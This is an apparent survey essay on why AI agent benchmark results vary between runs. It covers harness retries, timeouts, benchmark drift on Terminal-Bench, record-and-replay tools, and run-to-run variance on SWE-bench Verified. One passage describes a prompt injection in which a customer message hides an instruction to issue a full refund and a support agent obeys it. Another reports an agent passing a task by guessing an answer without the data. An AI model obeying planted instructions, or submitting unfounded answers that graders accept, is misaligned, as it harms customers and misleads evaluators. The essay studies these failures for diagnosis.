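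The word "noise" in Anthropic's title covers two effects. The first is the 6-point gap, a constant shift between configurations that would remain even if every configuration gave the same result each time. For example, an agent that always installs the large libraries will always fail `bn-fit-modify` under a tight enough limit. The second is nondeterminism, where the same configuration gives different results in different runs. This happens when a container usually stays just below its limit but occasionally spikes above it, so it fails in some runs and not others.

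An average error rate, like Geng and Neubig's average scores for teams of coding agents, can't distinguish failures that recur in every run from failures that vary by chance. If the system kills an average of 5 of the 89 containers (5.6%), it might kill the same five every time. Or each container might independently have a 5.6% chance of being killed, in which case the number killed would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2. To find out which, an experimenter would have to repeat each task in the same configuration and record which containers were killed. Anthropic describes both brief spikes and heavy installations, but its error rates don't show how much each contributed.

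Anthropic suggests running a benchmark at several times and on several days, which averages out chance failures. Averaging doesn't reduce the constant shift caused by a tight limit, even over a hundred runs. To remove that shift, both teams have to use the same limits.

A constant shift can become nondeterminism when nobody controls the configuration. If a service sends some runs to strict machines and others to lenient ones, a user who doesn't know which machine handled a run sees results that vary by chance. Anthropic noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because model services respond more slowly when busy.

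### How two seconds can change a run

Suppose an agent edits a program and runs its tests under the harness's 60-second limit. In one run the tests take 59 seconds, the agent sees that they all passed, and it finishes. In another they take 61 seconds because the machine is busy, so the harness stops them and reports a timeout. Because the model's input differs between the two runs, its output can differ even if the model is deterministic. After the timeout, the agent may conclude that the program contains an infinite loop and rewrite correct code.

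What happens after a failure depends on how the harness handles it. Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for the agent library Pydantic AI, distinguishes eight layers at which something may try again. Five of these are invisible to the model, and the other three add text to its history. With a deterministic model, the main responses to a failure have different consequences:

| What the harness does | What the model reads next | What can change |
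|---|---|---|
| Sends the same request again | Nothing about the failure | Only the timing, if the retry succeeds |
| Sends the request to another model | The other model's answer, as part of the history | The answer and everything after it |
| Asks the model to correct a failed tool call | A message about the failure | The model's next action and everything after it |
| Gives up | Nothing | The run ends with unfinished work |

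When a harness falls back to another model, the same request can produce different answers even if each model is consistent. This can look like nondeterminism in a single model. Pydantic AI records which model answered and which attempts failed, so a developer can check whether the harness switched models.

Even a hidden retry can repeat an action, because the original request may have succeeded although its reply never arrived. Pydantic warns that resending a failed request to create a batch of jobs can create a second batch. Retries at different layers also multiply. In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent may need three model requests to produce a valid final answer, the model provider's software tries each request up to three times, and the network layer tries each of those twice, for a total of up to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests. With a 10-second time limit on each attempt, they can take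 180 seconds, plus any waits in between. A delay this long could use up the time limit for the whole task, or let another agent change a shared file first.

### Forty calls to a deterministic model

Suppose a run makes 40 calls to a model that always gives the same output for the same text. Each call independently has a 5% chance of timing out. The probability that a run has at least one timeout is

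1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If the harness retries each call once without telling the model, only a call that fails twice can change the text. That has probability 0.05² = 0.0025 for each call, and the probability that it happens somewhere in the run is

1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.10.

A developer comparing two runs also needs to know how likely they are to follow the same path. Without retries, the probability that both runs succeed or both time out on a given call is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If every timeout changes what the model reads, the two runs stay the same through all 40 calls with probability 0.905⁴⁰, or about 2%. Allowing one retry per call raises this to about 82%.

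| How calls fail | Runs in which a failure reaches the model | Pairs of runs that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance for each call, no retry | 87% | 2% |
| 5% chance, one retry that also has a 5% chance of failing | 10% | 82% |
| 5% chance, one retry that has a 50% chance of failing | 64% | 14% |
| The same two calls always time out, with or without a retry | 100% | 100% |

The third row is included because failures often occur together. If a service is overloaded, a request resent a second later is likely to fail too, so a quick retry helps much less than the independent case suggests. In the last row, 5% of calls still time out, but the runs never differ because the same two calls time out every time. The limit is too short for those calls, so retrying them wastes time and the developer should raise the limit.

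These figures don't include the time that retries take. On average, two of the 40 calls time out on the first attempt, which adds 20 seconds to a run if each limit is 10 seconds. A single agent with plenty of time would lose only this time. In a system where several agents share files or search results, the 82% is too optimistic, because a delay can change the order in which the agents act even when no error reaches a model.

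### Timeouts and discarded attempts

Agents on Terminal-Bench often ran out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on version 2.0 and on a repaired version, 2.1. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 timed out. The share was 68% for agents in Claude Code and 18% for those in Google's Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models.

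Many of these timeouts would probably recur if the runs were repeated, because some agents were too slow for the limit. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, few timeouts remained except among the smallest models, and a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 closed. Some tasks stayed unsolved even with the extra time, so some of the attempts that timed out would have failed anyway. Terminal-Bench grades whatever an agent has produced when time runs out, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts it graded passed.

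Other attempts never produced a result to grade. In their breakdown of failures, Buchanan and colleagues kept only attempts that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or an agent timeout. They discarded about 27% of the original attempts, which had errors such as crashed containers, interruptions at the model provider and failed logins. That share is much higher than Anthropic's 5.8%, but it covers many providers and more kinds of error.

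How a benchmark treats such errors can matter more than how often they occur. In an invented set of 100 attempts, 27 end in infrastructure errors and 40 of the other 73 pass. The score is 40% if errors count as failures and 55% if the benchmark drops them. Dropping them is fair if they occur at random. But if large installations cause most of the crashes, dropping the crashed attempts hides the failures of agents that rely on them. A benchmark that reruns crashed attempts until they finish has a milder form of the same problem, since an agent gets extra chances only when it crashes.

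### Tasks that changed after release

A task can also change while its files stay the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed container images so that every run would start with the same software. However, the agents had internet access, and some tasks relied on packages, websites or services that later changed. Repeating a benchmark ten times in one day can't reveal this drift, because a website would be in the same state for every run but might be different six months later.

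To find such problems, Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents collect bug reports and records of earlier runs, then look for faults in each task and propose repairs. Human maintainers decided what to change. The audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks:

| Kind of fault | Tasks (some had more than one) |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 |
| Something outside the task changed after release | 12 |
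| Too little time or memory, or another fault in the environment | 8 |

Terminal-Bench (2026) counts nine tasks with changed dependencies, not twelve, in its own announcement of version 2.1. Drift is hard to identify from the files alone. When three cheaper models were compared as auditors, agreement about which tasks had drifted was low, so the audit relied on rerunning each task's reference solution. This catches any change that breaks the reference solution but could miss one that breaks only other valid approaches.

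Drift can raise scores as well as lower them. In the `overfull-hbox` task, a broken environment left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted some wrong outputs. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Drift was the only fault in eight of the tasks, and their average pass rate fell from about 45% to 40% after the maintainers repaired them. In five of the eight, including `overfull-hbox`, the maintainers changed only the reference solution, which agents don't see. Pass rates in the other four of those five still changed by 0 to 6.7 points, probably because of chance or further changes outside the tasks.

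In the four tasks whose only fault was in the environment, the average pass rate rose by 5 points. An earlier audit by the Chinese AI company Z.ai gives more direct evidence that such faults matter. Buchanan and colleagues cite Z.ai's figures, in which environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One repair limited the number of processor cores visible to a task. A program that starts one job per core can run out of memory on a machine with many cores, even if it works on a machine with fewer.

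Scores rose by up to 12 points in version 2.1, but none of the 19 agents moved more than three places in the ranking. Five tasks whose old tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. A developer comparing a new score on version 2.1 with an old one on version 2.0 could therefore mistake a repair to the benchmark for an improvement in the agent.

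### An eight-hour limit

Terminal-Bench used to enforce its time limits strictly. In September 2025, it removed a top entry from its leaderboard because the developer, OpenBlock Labs, had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when the limit for most was five minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student extra time in an exam. OpenBlock Labs ran its agent again with the correct limits and still came first.

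According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, some agents failed tasks in version 3.0, released in July 2026, because the limits didn't allow enough for the work. Version 4.0, released the next month, gives every task eight hours. To set the limits, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they should need, then choosing settings that didn't affect the scores.

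Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and the best models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length. The team also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so changes in scores don't isolate the effect of the new limits. Fable 5, for example, went from 33.8% to 44.5%, while Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. With the longer time limit, the benchmark also distinguishes much less between an agent that finishes in twenty minutes and one that takes seven hours.

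Under Terminal-Bench's new versioning rules, a change in the limits requires a complete rerun. *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that if only the tests change, the team can apply the new tests to saved work, but if the agent's environment changes, the agents have to do the task again. Rerunning is right even for agents that never reached the old time limit, because Terminal-Bench has told agents how long they have since version 3.0, so a new time limit changes the text that the model receives at the start.

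Scores still vary between runs with the generous limits. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives margins of 2.4 to 3.8 points for this variation, and the ranges for the top two entries, 64.8% ± 3.1 and 61.8% ± 2.9, overlap. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, also reports differences of several points between runs on SWE-bench Verified. These margins include variation from both the models and the software around them.

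## Replaying recorded runs with the model's answers held fixed

To separate variation in the model from variation in the surrounding software, one can save every answer the model gives during a run, then repeat the run with the saved answers in place of new ones. If the second run still differs from the first, the model can't be the cause.

This method, called record and replay, comes from debugging ordinary programs. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) describes a Linux tool that relies on processors being mostly deterministic. The tool draws a boundary around a group of processes and records what enters from outside, mainly the results of requests to the operating system and the timing of asynchronous events. During replay, the code inside the boundary runs again and, if the recording is complete, reaches the same states as before.

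For agents, the natural boundary runs around the harness, so the recording holds model answers and tool results. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a replay system for multi-agent runs called SymTrace, which saves each run as

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩.

T is the task, s₀ the starting state and c the configuration. R holds every request to a model or tool, with its result. G is a graph showing which events depended on which, and O is the order in which the events happened. SymTrace saves O separately because G may allow several orders. In the shared-note example, agents A and B don't depend on each other, so G allows either to write first, and only O shows which one did.

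To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the system from T, s₀ and c. Each time the harness calls a model or tool, SymTrace intercepts the request, compares it with the next record and returns the saved result if they match. From a step chosen in advance, it lets requests through to the real model and tools, so the run may end differently from the recorded one.

*NovaFabric* (2026) points out that some tools also use "replay" in a weaker sense, for sending recorded inputs to a live model, whose answers may then differ. Only a replay that substitutes stored answers is deterministic. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, likewise says that in ActiveGraph, a system that keeps an agent's whole state as a log of events, replaying the log is deterministic but running the agent is not.

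### Finding the right saved answer

A replay system needs a rule for matching each new request to a saved answer. ActiveGraph uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request. Chronicle, a testing tool described by Chawla and Koul (2026), counts how often the run has reached each marked place in the code.

| System | How it finds the saved answer | What happens without a match |
|---|---|---|
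| SymTrace | Position in the recorded order, and the content of the request | The replay stops |
| ActiveGraph | Hash of the messages, model name, tool definitions and output format | A new model call in permissive mode, an error in strict mode |
| Chronicle | Name of the place in the code, and the number of times the run has reached it | An error |

These rules would treat the shared note differently. Suppose A wrote first in the recorded run, so C read "Tuesday, Thursday" and answered "Tuesday". In the replay, B writes first, and C's request contains "Thursday, Tuesday". SymTrace would stop because the events are out of order. ActiveGraph would find no saved answer for the new text. Chronicle would return "Tuesday", since this is C's first call in both runs, and the replay would look correct even though the note had changed. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their count misses any reordering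 in which each call still happens the usual number of times, and they suggest adding a check on the order.

Matching requests by hash can fail in a different case, when an agent that samples sends the same request twice and gets two different answers. Both requests have the same hash, so the system also needs their positions to return the answers in the right order.

Strict matching can also stop a replay for a trivial reason, such as a prompt that contains the current time. ActiveGraph's rules therefore require code to take times and random values from the log or the runtime. Nothing enforces these rules in advance. Code that reads the clock directly passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one, which reports the first event that differs.

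### Seventy-one failed runs without a model

The clearest test of what varies when the model's answers are held fixed uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as a phone, Spotify and Venmo. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, started from 147 archived runs by a GPT-4o agent, 71 of which had failed. They reran the code the model had written in the failed runs, unchanged and step by step, in fresh copies of AppWorld, without calling the model.

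Liu and Lu replayed each run twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 replays. The declared setting seeded the random-number generator with 123 at the start and allowed each step 60 seconds. The other setting also reset the generator to 123 before every step. A run counted as a match under a setting only if both replays printed the same text as the original, made the same changes to the database, and got the same verdict and test counts from the benchmark's checker.

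Of the 71 runs, 42 matched under the declared settings and 68 matched with resetting. Resetting never turned a match into a mismatch. Three runs matched in neither setting. Two of them differed under resetting only in the wording of Python's error messages, and the third hit a resource limit before it finished.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what has to match:

| What has to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
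|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict and test counts only | 70 | 70 |

The run that hit the resource limit never reached a final database or verdict, so the counts in the lower two rows cannot exceed 70. Of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings, 25 were differences in the printed expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu let these 25 runs continue past the difference, 24 ended with the original database changes and verdict, and the other was the run that hit the resource limit. The remaining four mismatches were real differences in the database.

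Someone who looks only at verdicts would therefore see no nondeterminism here. Matching verdicts can also hide differences between runs of live agents. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The model reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. On one problem, it chose to quarantine a faulty record in every run but called the tool for alerting a human in only one run.

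### What the login tokens had to do with it

When an AppWorld agent logs in, it receives a token, a string that identifies the user in later requests. AppWorld draws the token's expiry time from Python's random-number generator. Each login uses up random numbers, so the next login gets a different expiry time unless something resets the generator. If the harness resets it before every step, logins can get the same expiry time, and even the same token, because the simulated clock doesn't move. In one archived run with 20 logins, the log contained only one distinct token, but the replay under the declared settings produced 20 distinct tokens.

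The archived runs thus behaved as if something had kept resetting the generator, although Liu and Lu could not establish what the original software did. The pattern across runs fits this explanation. All 41 runs with at most one login matched both under the declared settings and with resetting. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, 27 matched with resetting, but only one matched under the declared settings. That run had 20 logins but had printed only its first token.

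All 20 runs that used several apps logged in more than once, and none of them matched under the declared settings. A developer without this explanation could easily blame the mismatches on the complexity of the tasks.

The mismatches repeated from one replay to the next. For every run and each setting, either both replays matched the recording or neither did, and the four runs with database differences produced the same altered rows both times. Two repetitions can't rule out rare variation, but a run that differs from its recording in the same way each time points to a missing input, here the generator's position at each step. In Edwards's terms, the software is deterministic once that position is counted as an input.

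Checking can also cause mismatches. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after the benchmark's checker had run, matches fell from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with resetting. The checker had left some of the code connected to a different database, so the export read the wrong data. All ten runs affected with resetting matched again once the export used the original source.

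### A snapshot that leaves out the generator

A developer can save a snapshot partway through a run and restore it later instead of executing the run again from the start. This is faster, but it can lose the random-number generator's position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random, at rates of 5% or 20%. They replaced the model with a fixed script and compared each resumed run with the original run, which had continued without interruption.

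| How the run resumed | States that diverged, 5% failure rate | States that diverged, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Execution from the start, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot and generator position | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the generator's first four draws mean success, success, failure, success. The original run has used two draws by the time of the snapshot, so its next tool call fails, but the restored run starts again from the first draw, so its next call succeeds. Executing the run from the start avoids this because the earlier steps use the same two draws again.

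Five copies restored from one snapshot with the same seed agreed with each other in all 24 states because they all began at the same wrong position. A test of whether a snapshot works therefore has to compare restored copies with the original run or one rebuilt from the start, not only with each other.

In these tests the final grade never changed, because the script kept retrying a failed tool until it worked. A model might do something else after a failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

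### Matching runs that later diverge

Two replays can pass every check and still differ in a way that affects later results. Liu and Lu showed this with the run that had 20 logins. In both settings, the replay reproduced the original text, database changes and verdict, and the two final databases had identical contents. They then had both copies make the same request for a password-reset code. Both printed the same confirmation but stored different codes, because their generators were at different positions. The difference disappeared when they set both generators to the same position before the request.

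Either reset code would work, so that difference is harmless, but the difference in tokens is more serious. Liu and Lu wrote a short program that logs out with the current token, then uses the run's first token to read some data and add a playlist. With resetting, the two tokens were the same string, so logging out cancelled the token and both later requests failed. Under the declared settings, the tokens were different, so the requests succeeded and the playlist appeared. When Liu and Lu made the current token match the first in both cases, the requests failed in both.

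The researchers designed these programs to expose the hidden state, so the results don't show how often it would affect ordinary code. The main experiment also covers only one agent and one old version of AppWorld. In a smaller test on 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another benchmark of tool use, every replay matched.

The experiment may also understate the effect of a text difference, because the archived code doesn't change in response to the text. A live agent that saw a different expiry time might log in again at a different point. Developers can exclude expiry times from the comparison, but a model that receives them still gets a different prompt.

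### Replaying up to the point of failure

SymTrace switches from recorded answers to the live model partway through a replay. Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks once on each of three multi-agent frameworks: AG2, where agents converse; CrewAI, where agents with set roles follow a process; and Magentic-One, where a central agent directs the others. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. For each failed run, human annotators marked the earliest step where the agents made a correctable error that led to the failure.

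Luan and colleagues then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the task from the start, and three times by replaying the recording up to the marked step and continuing with live model calls. All runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a hosted service at temperature 0. A judge model checked whether the same failure had occurred.

| | Starting over | Replay up to the marked step |
|---|---|---|
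| Attempts that reproduced the failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

If every failure had the same 67.97% chance of recurring each time, starting over would reproduce about 31% of them three times in a row. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that some failures recur much more reliably than others. The same calculation for replay gives about 53%, almost exactly the observed figure. Fixing the earlier steps seems to have made the failures' chances of recurring more similar, but few became certain to recur.

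In a manual check of 72 of the judge's decisions, five were wrong and three were unclear. In all five errors, the judge missed a reproduction, so the true reproduction rates may be a little higher.

Before the marked step, replay holds the model's answers, the tool results and the order of events to the recording, while starting over lets them vary. The gap of 12.8 points between the methods measures the benefit of fixing everything before that step, and any of the three could account for it. After the marked step, all three can vary under both methods. On one AG2 task, three replays with identical histories gave three different unsupported answers without calling any tools in between, which points to the model as the source of the variation. On another task, Wikipedia's server answered normally in the original run but refused the replay's request because it had received too many requests.

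To isolate the effect of scheduling, an experimenter would have to vary the order of events while the model kept giving the same answers to the same prompts. A recording alone isn't enough, because a new order can produce prompts that have no saved answer. The experiment needs a model that also answers new prompts deterministically, such as one on a batch-invariant server.

Another reason SymTrace's results contain little evidence about scheduling is that most of the failures had few recorded events to reorder. In all 1,608 replays the recorded part matched completely, so the agents never acted in a different order. But 71% of the failures had only two or three recorded events before the marked step. For these, replay reproduced the failure 9.8 percentage points more often than starting over did. The advantage was 17.8 points with four to eight recorded events and 25.7 points with nine or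 more.

### Four conditions for an exact replay

Luan and colleagues list what has to be true for SymTrace to reconstruct a run:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration stay the same.
2. The system's own code always does the same thing when its state, inputs and saved results are the same.
3. The recording captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the system's state.
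4. The replay returns a saved result only after checking the request's position and content, and it checks each reconstructed event against the original's hash.

Under these conditions, the live model's randomness can't affect the recorded part of the run, because the replay doesn't use the model until that part is over. AppWorld's declared settings didn't meet the third condition because they left out the generator's position.

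SymTrace uses the recorded scheduling order only to check the replay and lets the framework's own scheduler set the actual order. If two agents race to write a file and their order changes during the replay, SymTrace detects the change and stops rather than making the early agent wait. A replay system for agents that really work in parallel would have to hold each call back until its recorded turn, or it might need many attempts to reproduce the order of a close race.

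Replay also doesn't repeat an action's effects on the outside world. If an agent created a web page in the recorded run, the replay returns the recorded tool result without creating the page. A live agent that later looks for the page will then fail for a new reason, because the page doesn't exist. A developer can prevent this by resetting the website and repeating the write, or by restoring a saved copy of the website. Luan and colleagues kept all 536 failures in their results without checking which ones depended on such effects, so some of the variation after the marked step may come from effects that the replay didn't reproduce.

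### Repairs that only resample

Developers often test a repair by running the task again. With a nondeterministic system, the second run may succeed even if the repair did nothing. Luan and colleagues measured how often this happens by restarting each of the 536 failures up to three times with no information about what had gone wrong. This repaired 6.9% of them. Showing the agents their failed answer and asking them to reflect on it repaired 4.3%, and adding instructions from a critic repaired 3.7%. The differences between these methods could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the feedback helped.

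Runs that had succeeded were far less stable. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed, slightly more than half. A single success after a change to this system is therefore weak evidence that the change worked.

A restarted run can produce an accepted answer without fixing the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never obtained the weather records, either in the original run or in the new attempts. One restarted run gave 30% as its answer, based on general knowledge of the climate, and the benchmark accepted it.

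Replay allows a more careful test, because the repair can start from the exact situation that went wrong. Luan and colleagues used rules and a judge model to find a suspicious step, replayed the run up to it, and told the agent what looked wrong. This repaired 20.2% of the failures in one attempt. Returning to a random step with a general instruction to check the work repaired 3.7%, so resuming partway doesn't by itself explain the result. However, the better method both chose the step and gave specific advice, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how often the agent would have succeeded from the same step without advice.

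Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include that last comparison. They restore a failed run to the moment before step t, substitute a new action a′ for the original action aₜ, and let the same agent continue k times. Then they do the same with the original action as a placebo. If Y is 1 when a continuation succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

ρ̂ = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

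If four of five continuations succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the original, we attribute the difference of 60 percentage points to the new action, not the full 80. The search experiment used a similar subtraction, with disagreement within one delivery order as the baseline.

Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that rarely corrected themselves, with an average placebo success rate of 3.5%. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action per failure, and the best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. The tasks ran in a fully deterministic simulated back office, and the software checked that every earlier observation was identical before it substituted an action. With one agent and a deterministic environment, any variation between continuations had to come from the model. Live tools or additional agents would add other sources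 of variation to both the replacement and placebo success rates, and five continuations might no longer be enough.

### Is the model call the only irreducible input?

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for finding the cause of a failure. Shah assumes that the model call is "the one irreducible nondeterministic input" and that the rest of the system is ordinary code that a developer can rerun from recorded inputs. The software keeps a run's actions before step k, has the model make the decision at step k again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how much the outcome depends on that step.

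In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and a support agent follows it. Repeating an early step that did not cause the refund may still prevent it, because the model also makes all the later decisions again. Shah therefore attributes the refund to the latest step at which a new decision still makes a detectable difference. In this example, that is the step where the agent decided on the refund, which comes before the step that issued it.

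The method works if the model is the only thing that varies. If a refund tool also timed out at random, some repetitions would avoid the refund for that reason, and the method could attribute the difference to the agent's decision. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that always respond the same way, and the formal tests use artificial systems with known causes, so neither tests this assumption.

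The premise doesn't hold everywhere, since 29 of 71 AppWorld replays failed to match with no model involved. Shah could call the generator's position reducible because a developer can record it, but a model call can be reducible in the same sense, depending partly on who runs the server. Shah reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated 34 calls on a server they controlled and got the same output every time, while none of four repeated calls to a hosted model matched.

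In other systems, nearly all the variation does seem to come from the model. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, recorded coding agents on SWE-bench and reran 11,702 of their actions in fresh containers. All but one action gave the original return code, the number that shows whether a command succeeded. When the same model then took over at temperature 0, a small Qwen model departed from its original actions in over 90% of the continuations, and a larger one did so in about half. The two models used different compressed number formats, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or serving caused the difference.

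Return codes are a fairly weak check, however. They wouldn't reveal a changed expiry time or a reordered list of files, and either would change the model's prompt. Some of the divergence that Gonuguntla attributes to serving could therefore have started in the containers.

### When the recording no longer applies

Gonuguntla's main experiment tested how long a recording remains useful after a decision changes. Researchers often evaluate routers (programs that choose which model handles each request) by combining recorded runs from different models. For an agent, this assumes that the rest of the recorded run would have happened even after switching models.

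When a different model took over a run about 30% of the way through, its first action differed from the recorded one in roughly three-quarters of cases. Only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states still applied. Predictions based on recorded runs were wrong in all five cases where success was either predicted or achieved. There were only five such cases because these models solved almost none of the tasks, but the result fits how quickly the actions diverged.

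This limits replay as a remedy for nondeterminism. A recording can reproduce an old run exactly, but it has no answers for a run that takes a different path. Khatchadourian makes the same point about tool results, noting that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes a call the list doesn't cover, so the experimenter needs a rule for such calls. The experimenter can stop the run, which keeps the replay faithful but ends the experiment, or make a live call, which lets the run continue but introduces new variation.

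### Turning a recorded failure into a test

Chronicle is designed to mix saved results with live execution. A developer marks the steps where the agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses a route, and Chronicle saves the input and output each time a run reaches one. When the developer tests a change, some of these steps return their saved results and others run with the new code.

In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool. The test replays the model's original faulty request from the recording and runs the real tool on it. It fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. With a live model, the test could pass even if the limit didn't work, because the model might not repeat its mistake.

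Replacing the tool's result with the saved one would not test the new code, because that code would never run. To compare the approaches, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in six such incidents. Tests that ran the tool detected 51 changes, while tests that replaced every call detected none. Most of the undetected changes could not have affected the outcome on the recorded input, and none let the original unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input, so a limit that works for this trade might fail for another.

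Full replays of the six incidents gave identical results 20 times in a row. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the incidents used simulated models that always gave the same answers. Each also had only three steps and no loops or retries.

Chronicle's guarantee covers only the calls a developer has marked, and only if their results depend entirely on their recorded inputs. A tool that reads the clock or a database can behave differently when it runs live in a test, much as AppWorld's logins did. Chronicle also can't yet record simultaneous tool calls or re-raise a recorded error during a replay. It can therefore save a model's bad decision as a test, but it can't yet do the same for a race between two agents or a timeout.

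## How far benchmark scores move when nothing is changed

The usual benchmark score for an agent is pass@1, the share of tasks it solves when it attempts each one once. An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so its score can change from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. They combined three models with two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at a higher temperature suggested for the model, producing 60,000 trajectories.

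The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs:

| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
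| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Greedy decoding did not make the scores steadier in any row. Any increase in variation may be due to chance, since ten runs are too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.7 from one of 1.2. Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11 to 15 points.

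A standard deviation of 1.5 points is enough to mislead someone who compares single runs. If two equally good agents each run once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so one will lead by at least 2 points about 35% of the time. To detect a true difference Δ between agents whose scores have standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 σ/Δ)²

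runs, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. With σ = 1.5, this comes to nine runs each for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in the score on 500 tasks implies an average variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, for each task's pass/fail result. The probability that two runs give different results on a task is twice its variance, so two runs would differ on about 110 of the 500 tasks, even if their total scores were nearly equal.

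*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, reports results from two configurations that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts had the same setup. At temperature 0, they still gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

Newer models also vary, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its whole evaluation three times for several of them. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whose grades differed by only 0.001. Scores on smaller benchmarks tend to vary more because they average over fewer tasks. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), run-to-run noise ranged from 0.87 points for one agent on 200 tasks to 4.00 points for another on 100 harder tasks.

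### Where two runs first differ

Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token that differed between two runs of the same task. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1 and token 32 at temperature 0. All four medians fall within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django splits results into pages. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

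Neither run had used a tool by token 94, so no tool result could have caused the split. The model had received the same text and produced different output without any sampling, which suggests that the inference server caused the difference. A changing batch size is a likely explanation. Most of the other splits at temperature 0 also came very early, so many of them probably have a similar cause.

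But the position of the first difference doesn't show how much of the spread in scores comes from the model. Once the text of two runs differs, their tool calls differ too, and any later variation in the tools is hard to see. If the model had been deterministic, timeouts or changes in the environment might still have separated the runs later and produced a similar spread. Bjarnason and colleagues name both inference engines and environments as causes but never hold one fixed while varying the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the spread at temperature 0 to "infrastructure nondeterminism". That may be right if infrastructure includes the inference server, but the experiment can't show that containers or tools contributed.

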